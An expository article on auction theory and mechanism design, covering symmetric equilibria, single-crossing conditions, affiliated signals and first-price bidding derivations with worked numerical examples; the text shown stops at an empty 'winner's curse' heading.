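# Symmetry and single-crossing conditions in auctions and mechanism design

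## Auctions as games of private information, and the two conditions

An auction is a selling procedure in which bids decide who gets an object and who pays what. Auction theory, a branch of game theory, studies how people bid when each knows something the others do not. Mechanism design starts from the outcome that a seller or government wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants with private information will produce it. Both fields have general definitions of equilibrium, but most of their exact results depend on additional assumptions. One is symmetry, which means, roughly, that the rules treat all bidders alike or that the bidders are interchangeable. Another is single crossing, under which more favorable private information always makes a higher bid more attractive.

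The theory dates from Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which analysed the common auction formats as games. Single crossing came from other areas of economics. James Mirrlees used it in 1971 to study income taxes, and Michael Spence used it in 1973 to study education as a signal to employers. In both settings, abler people find it easier to earn or study more.

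### Formats, types and bidding rules

In the smallest interesting case, two bidders want one object. Each knows her own value for it, a number v between 0 and 1, and knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, whatever her own value is. A bidder's private information is called her type, or signal, and here it is her value v. Each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bid wins.

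In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder with value v who wins at b gains v − b. In a second-price auction the winner pays the losing bid. In an all-pay auction both bidders pay what they bid, but only the winner gets anything. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, notes that economists use this format to model lobbying and arms races. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, is strategically the same as a first-price auction, and an English auction, in which bids rise, leads to the same result as a second-price auction when bidders know their own values, so neither needs separate treatment here.

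A bidding rule, or strategy, assigns a bid to every type a bidder might have, including those she does not have, because her opponent does not know which type he is facing. Vickrey compared the situation to a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a deck of known composition, looks at it, and bids without seeing the other cards. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a bidding rule for each bidder such that no bidder of any type gains on average by bidding differently, given the others' rules.

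In the first-price auction above, "bid half your value" is such a rule for both. If the opponent follows it, a bid b of at most 1/2 wins when the opponent's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. The expected payoff is therefore (v − b) · 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.4 wins four times in five and expects 0.32. A bid of 0.3 would give her an expected 0.30, as would a bid of 0.5, which always wins. Vickrey showed that with N such bidders the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, so with ten bidders each bids nine tenths of her value.

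The same kind of check works for the all-pay auction. If the opponent bids half the square of their value, a bidder with value v who bids z²/2 wins with probability z and has an expected payoff of vz − z²/2, which is highest at z = v. The bidder with value 0.8 therefore bids 0.32.

In a second-price auction, a bidder does not need to predict what the others will bid. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. If she bids below her value v, she risks losing when she could have won at a price below v. If she bids above v, she risks winning at a price above v. Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is optimal whatever the others do.

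That last case is unusual. In most auctions the unknowns are whole functions, and each is optimal only given the others. With 100 possible values and 100 possible bids, a single bidder has 100^100 bidding rules. She cannot rank them until she knows how often each bid wins, which depends on her opponents' rules, which depend on hers. The half-value rule was easy to check because somebody had already guessed it. Vickrey warned that finding equilibria involves "extremely difficult mathematics in all but the simplest cases", and he called the case of unequal bidders intractable.

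Some games of this kind have no equilibrium, at least if the players may not randomise. Athey describes an example by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal in which two players each choose one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the actions match. Their types are correlated but have no direct effect on the payoffs. Player 1 wants to copy whatever rule player 2 adopts, while player 2 wants to reverse whatever rule player 1 adopts, so no pair of fixed rules is an equilibrium.

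### What a bidder knows about the others

The example assumed independent private values, meaning that each bidder knows her own value and can infer nothing from it about anyone else's. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, use the sale of a painting to show how much this excludes. Assuming private values rules out resale at an unknown price, prestige from owning what others admire, and doubts about authenticity. Assuming independence rules out the possibility that a buyer who finds the painting beautiful can infer that others will too.

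One can relax the two halves separately. Relaxing independence while keeping private values gives affiliated private values. Affiliation is a strong form of positive correlation in which a higher type for one bidder makes higher types for the others more likely. Write f for the joint probability density of the types, or for their joint probability when there are finitely many, and let x and x′ be any two lists of types, one entry per bidder. The types are affiliated if

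f(x ∨ x′) · f(x ∧ x′) ≥ f(x) · f(x′),

where x ∨ x′ ("x or x′") takes the larger entry in each position and x ∧ x′ ("x and x′") takes the smaller. Suppose two bidders can each have a high or a low type, with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 2 high | Bidder 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 high | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Bidder 1 low | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Let x be (high, low) and x′ be (low, high). Their componentwise maximum is (high, high) and their minimum is (low, low). The inequality holds because 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 is greater than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. A bidder believes there is about a 73% chance that her rival's type is high if her own type is high, and about a 33% chance if her own type is low.

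Affiliation depends on how one bidder's type shifts the odds for the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences paraphrases it as matching types being more likely than opposite ones, which fits the table but not the definition. Suppose bidder 1 is high with probability 0.9 and bidder 2 is high with probability 0.1, independently. Independent types always satisfy the inequality with equality. Here both sides equal 0.0081, so the types are affiliated even though they differ 82% of the time.

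Relaxing the private-values half gives interdependent values, where the object's value to one bidder depends on what other bidders know. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) writes bidder i's value as a function vᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ) of everyone's signals. The standard example is oil prospectors bidding for a tract after private geological tests, where each would revise her estimate if she saw a rival's results. She does not know her own value when she bids, so she cannot follow the advice to bid it. Private values are the special case vᵢ = sᵢ. At the opposite extreme, the value is the same for everyone and only the estimates differ, and a bidder who forgets that she wins when the others' estimates are lower than hers will tend to overpay.

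Interdependence concerns payoffs and affiliation concerns probabilities, so either can occur without the other. Milgrom and Weber's general model allows both at once.

### Three meanings of symmetry

An auction's rules are symmetric, and the mechanism is anonymous, when they treat bids the same regardless of who submits them. Bidders are symmetric when swapping them would not change the joint distribution of types or the payoffs. Their types may still be correlated, as in the table. An equilibrium is symmetric when every bidder uses the same bidding strategy.

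Authors often assume all of these together, so it is easy to forget that they are different. Dasgupta and Maskin consider a first-price auction with private values in which bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's between 0 and 10. The rules are symmetric, but the bidders and the equilibrium are not. Bidder 2 with value 10 must bid the same as bidder 1 with value 1, because if she bid more, she could lower her bid slightly and still be certain to win. Bidder 2 with a value slightly under 10 therefore bids slightly less than this common maximum and loses to bidder 1 with value 1, who values the object about a tenth as much.

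If the same two people bid in a second-price auction, both bidding their values is a symmetric equilibrium, even though the bidders are unequal. An equilibrium can also be asymmetric when the rules and the bidders are both symmetric. For example, if the two identical bidders have values between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium of the second-price auction for one always to bid 1 and the other always to bid 0. The high bidder wins and pays nothing, so she cannot do better. The other could win only by paying 1, which is at least what the object is worth to her, so she cannot do better either. Finally, the rules can be asymmetric when the bidders are symmetric, as when a seller sets a minimum price for only one of them.

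### Single crossing in own bid and type

Single crossing in own bid and type holds if, for any two bids, whenever some type weakly prefers the higher bid to the lower one, every higher type does too, and the same is true of strict preference. As the bidder's type rises, the gain from raising the bid then changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. Increasing differences is a stronger property, which requires that this gain never fall as the type rises.

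A bidder with value v who wins at price b gets v − b. If a bid b wins with probability P(b), her expected payoff is (v − b) · P(b). Suppose the opponent bids half his value, so that P(b) = 2b. Raising the bid from 0.2 to 0.3 then lifts the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and the expected payoff changes by 0.6(v − 0.3) − 0.4(v − 0.2) = 0.2v − 0.1. This gain increases with v and crosses zero at v = 0.5. Its slope, 0.2, is the extra probability of winning. A higher bid never wins less often, so the slope is never negative. Increasing differences, and therefore single crossing, holds here whatever rule the opponent follows, provided the opponent's type is independent of the bidder's.

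If the bidder enjoys risk, single crossing can hold without increasing differences. Suppose she values a money gain of x at x². The gain from raising the bid is now 0.6(v − 0.3)² − 0.4(v − 0.2)², which is −0.004 at v = 0.3, −0.012 at v = 0.5 and 0.006 at v = 0.8. Increasing differences fails because the gain falls over part of the range. Single crossing still holds because, from v = 0.3 upwards, the gain changes sign only once, at about 0.75. This agrees with Athey's test for private, independent values, which allows a first-price bidder to like risk as long as the logarithm of her utility is concave, as it is for x².

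The stronger property is still useful because a bidder must average over the types her opponents might have, and single crossing can fail after averaging. *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) gives an example. The function sin(s) + 2 is always positive and −2 is always negative, so neither ever crosses from positive to negative, but their sum, sin(s), does so repeatedly. Averaging preserves increasing differences because a sum of increasing functions is increasing.

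For that reason Athey requires expected payoffs to satisfy single crossing in a bidder's own bid and type whenever all opponents use monotone strategies, meaning that a higher type never bids less. Under this condition and some technical assumptions, a monotone equilibrium exists. Reny and Zamir (2004) point out that the condition can fail with three or more asymmetric bidders whose signals are affiliated and whose values are interdependent.

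### Single crossing across bidders

Economists also use "single crossing" for a condition on bidders' values rather than their bids. Single crossing across bidders means that a bidder's signal changes that bidder's own value at least as much as it changes any other bidder's. Dasgupta and Maskin use a strict version and need it only where it matters for the allocation, which is when bidders i and j tie for the highest value. At those ties, ∂vᵢ/∂sᵢ must exceed ∂vⱼ/∂sᵢ.

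In one example, buyer 1's value is s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃, buyer 2's is s₂ + ¼s₁ + ½s₃, and buyer 3's is s₃. An extra unit of s₁ adds 1 to buyer 1's value, ¼ to buyer 2's and nothing to buyer 3's. The other two signals also raise their own holder's value most, so the single-crossing condition holds. It fails when a prospector tests for oil that a rival can extract more cheaply, and each extra unit the test reveals is worth 2 to her and 3 to the rival. Failures like this can make it impossible for any auction to allocate the good efficiently. With private values the condition holds trivially because no buyer's signal affects another buyer's value, and for the same reason it does not help to work out how people bid.

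### Truthful reporting, and three questions

Mechanism designers often have bidders report their types instead of bidding. An allocation rule turns the reports into each bidder's probability of getting the object, and a payment rule turns them into what each bidder pays. The mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is optimal for every type, where "optimal" can be defined by any of three standards.

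A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if reporting truthfully maximizes each type's expected payoff over the others' types, provided the others also report truthfully. A first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed has this property if bidders report their values and the seller bids half of each reported value on that bidder's behalf.

Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, each participant does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report, true or false. The second-price auction with private values is the classic example.

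Under ex post incentive compatibility, a bidder who learned everyone's type would not regret reporting her own honestly, provided the others had also been honest. With private values, this is equivalent to dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, but the others' honesty matters when values are interdependent, because a rival's lie can distort her estimate of the object's value.

Proving that one of these auctions has an equilibrium doesn't always provide a formula for it or a way to compute it in reasonable time. For a first-price auction with discrete bids and symmetric bidders whose values are independent, economists had proofs of existence but no general formula, and *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm. When values as well as bids are discrete and the values may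 be correlated in any way, *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected.

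## What symmetry alone guarantees

Every finite symmetric game, meaning one with finitely many players and actions, has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Nash proved this in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), directly after his better-known theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. The shared strategy may have to be mixed, meaning that players choose their actions at random according to set probabilities.

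### Nash's argument

The game of Chicken shows that a symmetric equilibrium can require randomising. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a driver who swerves gets 0 if the other driver also swerves and −1 if not. A driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, either would do better to go straight, and if both go straight, either would do better to swerve. Suppose instead that each driver swerves with probability p. Swerving then earns −(1 − p) on average, and going straight earns p − 10(1 − p). Both equal −0.1 at p = 0.9, so swerving with that probability is a best reply to itself.

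To prove that every finite symmetric game has such a strategy, it is natural to start from any strategy that everyone shares, find one player's best reply to it, and look for a strategy that is its own best reply. The difficulty is that best replies jump. In Chicken the best reply is always to swerve if p is below 0.9 and always to go straight if p is above it. Nash therefore used a gentler adjustment. Suppose everyone else plays the shared strategy s. For each action a, let g(a) be the amount by which a would earn more than s, or zero if it would earn no more. The adjusted strategy gives action a the probability

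s′(a) = (s(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G),

where G is the sum of the gains over all actions. In Chicken with p = 0.5, swerving earns −0.5, going straight earns −4.5, and the mixture earns −2.5. Swerving has a gain of 2 and going straight has none, so p rises to (0.5 + 2)/(1 + 2), or about 0.83. With p = 1, going straight has a gain of 1 and p falls to 0.5. Somewhere in between, the adjustment must leave p alone, and it does so at 0.9.

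The general proof works the same way. The adjustment varies continuously with s. Because the players are in identical positions, it changes all their strategies in the same way, so a shared strategy always becomes another shared strategy. The shared strategies form a closed, bounded, convex set, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point s, every gain must be zero. Some action that s uses earns no more than s does, so that action has no gain. If any other action had a gain, the larger denominator would reduce the first action's probability, and s would not be a fixed point. Since there are no gains, no player can improve by switching, and s is an equilibrium strategy.

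Hefti (2017), in *Equilibria in symmetric games*, applies Brouwer's theorem directly to best replies. This works because he assumes that payoffs are smooth and that each player's payoff has a single peak in the player's own choice, so the best reply is unique and varies continuously. The resulting equilibrium involves no randomising. Symmetry alone does not guarantee such an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric and has none, as Iimura and Watanabe (2012) point out in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*. They prove that one exists if the payoffs satisfy a discrete form of concavity, and that in one such equilibrium any two players' strategies are at most one step apart.

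An auction with finitely many possible types and bids has an equilibrium in which all bidders use the same strategy, possibly a mixed one, if the bidders are symmetric and the rules treat them alike, including in ties. This follows from Nash's theorem on finite symmetric games, because each bidder has finitely many pure strategies. The result holds even if types are correlated or values are interdependent.

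### Infinite games

Most auction theory lets values and bids vary continuously, so Nash's theorem does not apply. Some infinite symmetric games have no equilibrium at all. In one example, two people each name a number below 1, the higher number wins a dollar, and a tie splits it. Whatever the opponent's strategy, even a random one, a player can win almost every time by naming a number close enough to 1. In equilibrium each player would therefore have to expect the whole dollar, which is impossible because they have only one dollar between them.

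Fey (2011), in *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria*, asked whether a symmetric game that has an equilibrium must also have a symmetric one. It must if the game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. If the strategies (σ, τ) form an equilibrium, then by symmetry so do (τ, σ). In such games, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so (σ, σ) is one too.

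Other symmetric games may have no symmetric equilibrium. In one of Fey's two examples, each of two players chooses a number from 0 to 1, and both receive the larger of the two numbers, except that both receive nothing if both choose exactly 1. If one player chooses 1 and the other chooses anything less, both get 1, the highest possible payoff, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose both players use the same strategy, which chooses 1 with probability q. If q is positive, choosing 1 earns 1 − q on average, because it earns nothing when the other player also chooses 1. A number slightly below 1 earns more. With q = 0.2, for example, choosing 1 earns 0.8 and choosing 0.9 earns at least 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. So the strategy sometimes chooses 1 even though 1 is not a best reply. If q is zero, 1 is the only best reply, because it earns 1 for certain and every other number earns less, but the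 strategy never chooses it. In both cases, the strategy is not a best reply to itself.

The failure is narrow. If both players choose 0.99, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching. (Fey writes that even the approximate equilibria of this game are asymmetric, but this one is symmetric.) The payoff jumps at a single point. Fey's other example is zero-sum except at two points, which are its only equilibria.

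Fey's examples have a closed and bounded action set and discontinuous payoffs. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*, constructed two-player examples with continuous payoffs and action sets that are not compact, for instance because they are unbounded or lack an endpoint. If the payoffs are continuous and the action sets are compact, a symmetric equilibrium always exists. Xefteris (2015), in *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria*, showed that Fey's positive result for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to more players. One of his examples is the Hotelling–Downs model with three candidates, a standard model of elections in which candidates choose policy positions to attract voters. Economists and political scientists had worked with this game for decades.

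An auction with continuous bids has compact action sets if bids are capped, but its payoffs jump at every tie, where a slightly higher bid turns a possible loss into a certain win. Fey cites several papers that prove an equilibrium exists in certain classes of discontinuous symmetric games, including Dasgupta and Maskin (1986). For the standard auctions, it is often simpler to derive a bidding rule and check that it is an equilibrium.

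### Asymmetric equilibria and uniqueness

Even when a symmetric equilibrium exists, identical players may play an asymmetric one. The second-price auction has many asymmetric equilibria, including one in which one bidder always bids 1 and all her rivals always bid 0. With three bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller then gets nothing, compared with an average of 0.5 if all bid their values, and the object goes to the bidder who values it most only a third of the time.

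*All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) characterises the full set of equilibria of the second-price (Vickrey) auction with three or more bidders and independent private values. The structure is easiest to see in the abstract of a follow-up on sales of several identical units, *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, by Blume, Heidhues and colleagues. In one class of equilibria there is a threshold, say 0.4, and everyone with a value above 0.4 bids that value. Below 0.4, one privileged bidder bids 0.4 and the others bid 0. If her value is 0.1 and nobody else's exceeds 0.4, she wins and pays nothing, even if another bidder values the object at 0.39, because that bidder would have to pay 0.4 to beat her. A threshold of 0 gives truthful bidding, and a threshold of 1 gives the extreme case in which one bidder always bids 1.

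There are two ways to dismiss these equilibria. First, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, so the privileged bidder's rule is a strange one to adopt. Second, a slight change to the auction eliminates them. Blume and Heidhues show that any effective reserve price, a minimum that the winner must pay, leaves only one equilibrium. The privileged bidder can no longer bid high regardless of her value, because with a value below the reserve she would pay more than the object is worth to her. The others then have a chance of winning at the reserve price, so they have a reason to bid again.

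Similar equilibria appear in other symmetric games. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for random draws until they get one they are willing to submit, and the best submission wins a prize. The game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In it, if there are three players and each draw costs a tenth of the prize, players accept only draws in the top 30%. With two players this is the only equilibrium, but with three or more there are also asymmetric equilibria in which some players are passive.

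Hefti gives separate tests for how many symmetric equilibria a game has and whether it has asymmetric ones. Suppose that each of two players chooses a number from 0 to 1, and plot one player's best reply against the other's choice. A symmetric equilibrium is a point where this curve meets the diagonal, so there is only one if the curve can cross the diagonal only from above. If (a, b) is an asymmetric equilibrium, so is (b, a), and the curve passes through both points. The straight line between them has a slope of −1, so a smooth curve must also have a slope of −1 somewhere between them. If the slope is always greater than −1, there are no asymmetric equilibria.

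Three best-reply rules show that the answer to one of the two questions doesn't determine the answer to the other. If a formula gives a number outside the range, the best reply is the nearest endpoint.

| Best reply to x | Symmetric equilibria | Asymmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.5x | both choose 0.6 | none |
| 1.5 − 2x | both choose 0.5 | one chooses 0, the other 1 |
| 2x − 0.5 | both choose 0, both 0.5, or both 1 | none |

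With more players, one can apply the slope test to any two while holding the others fixed. The test does not carry over directly to auctions, because a bidding rule is a function and the best reply to it need not vary smoothly. There is also no general shortcut, since Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014) proved in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a finite symmetric two-player game has an asymmetric equilibrium is NP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions are easy to check.

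### Computing a symmetric equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not show how to find it. Finding one shared strategy is in general no easier than finding two different ones. This follows from a 1950 construction by David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, which turns any two-player game into a symmetric one whose symmetric equilibria reveal the equilibria of the original.

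Let A and B be the payoff tables of the row player and the column player, with all entries positive. (Adding a constant to every payoff makes them so and does not change the equilibria.) In the new game, each player may choose any action of either role. If both choose actions from the same role, both get 0. Otherwise they get what the original game pays. The payoff table of the new game, in the form that Mehta and colleagues write out, is

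M = [ 0  A ; Bᵀ  0 ],

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose that the row player has actions r1 and r2, the column player has c1 and c2, and A = [4 1; 1 2] and B = [1 2; 2 1]. A player of the new game then gets:

| Own action | Other plays r1 | Other plays r2 | Other plays c1 | Other plays c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| r2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
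| c2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The symmetric equilibrium gives r1, r2, c1 and c2 the probabilities 7/26, 7/26, 3/26 and 9/26. Every action earns 21/26 against this strategy, so no player gains by switching. Rescaling each role's probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1/2 each for r1 and r2, 1/4 for c1 and 3/4 for c2, which is the equilibrium of the original game. Rescaling always produces an equilibrium of the original game because a row action earns a payoff only against column actions, so the row actions in use must be best replies to the column part of the strategy, and vice versa. Both roles must appear in the strategy, because if everyone played row actions, all would get 0 and any column action would earn more.

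A fast method for symmetric games would therefore work for all two-player games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, describe the class PPAD through a puzzle. Given the start of one path in a network of one-way paths and loops too large to write out, the task is to find another end of a path. Another end must exist, but no one knows an efficient way to find one.

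The results for approximate equilibria are a little more encouraging. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Until 2026 the best efficient algorithms guaranteed an ε of about 1/3, with or without symmetry. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) lowered this to about 0.293 for symmetric games, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.310 for all two-player games. Because of symmetry, Jaillet and Farina need to adjust only one strategy and reduce only one number, the most that a player could gain by abandoning that strategy.

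Requiring an equilibrium to be symmetric can make it harder to find. In team games, where all players receive the same payoff, finding an equilibrium is trivial, because the outcome with the highest payoff in the table is always one. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries is in general as hard as a broad class of problems that people solve by gradient descent, for which no efficient method is known. They also show that recognising symmetry can be difficult. Checking whether players are interchangeable is easy if their actions have matching labels, but if one may also relabel the actions, it is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

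Symmetry helps a great deal when it makes most actions interchangeable. Rotating the three actions in rock-paper-scissors leaves the game unchanged, so a strategy that respects this symmetry must play each action a third of the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that equilibria are efficiently computable whenever the symmetries leave only a fixed number of distinct groups of actions. Swapping bidders in an auction does not make a bid of 0.3 interchangeable with a bid of 0.4. It reduces the problem from finding N bidding rules, each optimal against the others, to finding a single rule that is optimal when the other N − 1 bidders use it too. That rule is still an unknown function, and symmetry alone is not enough to find it.

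## Solving the auction with symmetric bidders

A symmetric auction is much easier to solve if we also assume that the common bidding rule is increasing. The bidder with the highest value then always wins, so a bidder can calculate her chance of winning from the distribution of her rivals' values, without knowing the rule. The problem reduces to a differential equation with one unknown function.

### The first-price auction with independent values

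Suppose n bidders have private values between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that one bidder's value is below z. All n − 1 rivals of a given bidder have values below z with probability G(z) = F(z)^(n−1). The slope of G, written g(z), is the probability density of the highest rival value.

Suppose the rivals all use an increasing rule b. A bidder with value v can then choose which type to imitate instead of choosing an amount of money. If she bids b(z), as type z would, she wins when every rival's value is below z, and her expected payoff is

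U(z, v) = (v − b(z)) · G(z).

Imitating a slightly higher type raises her chance of winning at the rate g(z), and each win is worth v − b(z). It also raises her bid at the rate b′(z), which she pays with probability G(z). If b is an equilibrium, type v gains nothing by imitating her neighbours, so the two effects must cancel at z = v:

(v − b(v)) · g(v) = b′(v) · G(v).

Moving the terms with b to one side gives b′(v)G(v) + b(v)g(v) = v·g(v). The left-hand side is the derivative of b(v)G(v), which is type v's expected payment. Integrating from 0 to v and dividing by G(v) gives the bidding rule:

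b(v) = (1/G(v)) · ∫₀ᵛ y·g(y) dy.

In *Auction Theory*, Levin (2004) interprets this to mean that a bidder with value v bids the average highest rival value, given that all rivals have values below v.

With uniform values, G(v) = v^(n−1) and the rule becomes b(v) = (n − 1)v/n, as Vickrey found. The highest of n uniform values averages n/(n + 1), so the seller's expected revenue is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 with two bidders, 1/2 with three and 9/11 with ten. The second-highest value also averages (n − 1)/(n + 1), so a second-price auction earns the same on average. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which covers all auctions that allocate the object in the same way when types are independent and the lowest type expects to pay nothing.

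The integration started from an expected payment of 0 for type 0. Milgrom and Weber show that this starting point requires a minimum bid. If bids could be negative without limit, two bidders with uniform values could both bid v/2 − k/v for any positive k. Every type would then expect to earn k more, at the seller's expense. A minimum bid of 0 rules this out. With a higher minimum r, type r bids r, and the integration starts there. For two uniform bidders, the bidding rule becomes v/2 + r²/(2v), so a minimum of 0.5 raises the bid of type 0.8 from 0.4 to about 0.56.

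### Why the first-order condition is enough

The condition above says only that small changes do not help. A bidder might still do better by imitating a type far from her own. To rule that out, take the slope of U for type v at any z, which is (v − b(z))g(z) − b′(z)G(z). The differential equation holds at every type, including z, so b′(z)G(z) equals (z − b(z))g(z). Substituting this leaves

∂U/∂z = (v − z) · g(z).

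The payoff therefore rises until z = v and falls afterwards, so no type gains by imitating any other. With three uniform bidders, type 0.6 expects a payoff of 0.072 from her own bid of 0.4. Imitating type 0.5 would give her 0.067, and imitating type 0.7 would give her 0.065.

This step relies on single crossing in own bid and type. Type z is indifferent to a small increase in her bid. A higher type gains more from the extra chance of winning and faces the same extra cost, so she wants to bid more than type z. A lower type wants to bid less.

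Milgrom (2005), in *Economics 136*, proves a general version of this result. If single crossing holds, an increasing rule that satisfies the first-order condition throughout is optimal among the bids that some type makes. Bids that no type makes need a separate check. In Milgrom's example, everybody bids $10 in a first-price auction. No type gains by imitating another, since all bid the same, but anybody who values the object at more than $10 could bid slightly more and be sure of winning. The rule b passes this check because a bid above b(1) costs more without winning more often, and nobody may bid below 0.

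The two properties enter the derivation at different points:

| Step | Property that justifies it |
|---|---|
| All bidders use one rule, b | Symmetry |
| The rule is increasing | Single crossing |
| Bidding b(z) wins with probability G(z) | Symmetry and an increasing rule |
| The first-order condition is one equation in one unknown | Symmetry |
| The solution is optimal for every type | Single crossing |

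Without symmetry, the highest rival value that a bid beats depends on the rival's bidding rule as well as the bidder's own, so the equations for unequal bidders must be solved together. With symmetry, the solution is the only symmetric equilibrium. Levin notes that the common rule in any such equilibrium must be continuous and strictly increasing. If a range of types all made the same bid, one of them could beat all the others by bidding slightly more, and if there were a gap in the bids, the bidder just above it could bid less and win just as often.

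### Affiliated signals and interdependent values

Milgrom and Weber took the same steps in their general model, which allows both affiliated signals and interdependent values. The bidders are still symmetric, so every bidder's value is the same function of her own signal and the others' signals, and rearranging the others' signals among them does not change her value.

Let x be a bidder's own signal and y the highest signal among her rivals, and let v(x, y) be the expected value of the object to her given both. Affiliation ensures that v never falls as either signal rises, and Milgrom and Weber assume that it strictly rises with x. With private values, v(x, y) is simply x.

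In the equilibrium of the second-price auction, a bidder with signal x bids b(x) = v(x, x), the object's expected value to her if her strongest rival has the same signal. Suppose the rivals follow this rule and the strongest has signal y. If she wins, she pays v(y, y) for an object worth v(x, y) to her on average, so she gains when y is below x and loses when y is above x. A bid of v(x, x) therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable. Unlike bidding one's value in the private-values case, this is not a dominant strategy, because what she learns from winning at a given price depends on how the others bid.

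For the first-price auction, let G(y|x) be the probability that all rival signals are below y when her own is x, and let g(y|x) be the corresponding density. The first-order condition is now

b′(x) = (v(x, x) − b(x)) · g(x|x)/G(x|x),

and the lowest type bids v at her own signal. The solution is

b(x) = ∫ v(y, y) dL(y|x), where L(y|x) = exp(−∫ from y to x of g(t|t)/G(t|t) dt).

The first integral runs over all signals y up to x. The function L(y|x) gives the total weight on signals up to y, and it reaches 1 at y = x. The first-price bid of a bidder with signal x is therefore a weighted average of the second-price bids that types up to x would make. If signals are independent, L(y|x) is G(y)/G(x), and if values are also private, the formula becomes the earlier one.

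The proof that this rule is optimal again depends on single crossing. If type x imitates type z, a slightly higher bid pays if

(v(x, z) − b(z)) · g(z|x)/G(z|x) > b′(z).

The two sides are equal when x = z. For a higher x, the left-hand side is larger for two reasons. The object is worth more to the bidder, and affiliation raises the ratio g(z|x)/G(z|x), which measures how likely the highest rival signal is to be at z, given that it is no higher than z. A bidder with a good signal believes that her rivals also have good signals, so a small increase in her bid raises her chance of winning by a larger proportion. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, extended this monotonicity argument to asymmetric bidders.

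### A worked example

The lecture notes *Auctions 3* apply the formulas to two bidders. S₁, S₂ and T are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. Bidder i sees only the signal Xᵢ = Sᵢ + T, and the object is worth (X₁ + X₂)/2 to each bidder. In an oil auction, for example, T could be a feature of the tract that affects both companies' tests, while S₁ and S₂ could each affect only one company's test. The shared T makes the signals affiliated.

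A bidder with signal x whose rival has signal y values the object at v(x, y) = (x + y)/2. Since v(x, x) = x, she bids x in a second-price auction.

The first-price bid requires G(x|x), the chance that the rival's signal is below x when hers is x. Take x no higher than 1. For any y up to x, the two signals can be x and y only if T is between 0 and y, so the joint density is y. The density of x alone is also x, so g(y|x) = y/x. Adding this up from 0 to x gives G(x|x) = x/2. At y = x the density g(x|x) is 1, so the ratio of the two is 2/x. A similar calculation gives 2/x for signals between 1 and 2. The weighting function is then

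L(y|x) = exp(−2 ln(x/y)) = (y/x)²,

and the bid is the integral of y · 2y/x² from 0 to x, which is 2x/3.

The lower of the two signals averages 1/2 for T plus 1/3 for the smaller of S₁ and S₂, so the seller earns 5/6 on average in the second-price auction. The higher signal averages 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, and the seller earns two thirds of that, or 7/9, in the first-price auction. The object is worth 1 on average, so the bidders together keep 1/6 in the second-price auction and 2/9 in the first-price auction.

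### The winner's curse

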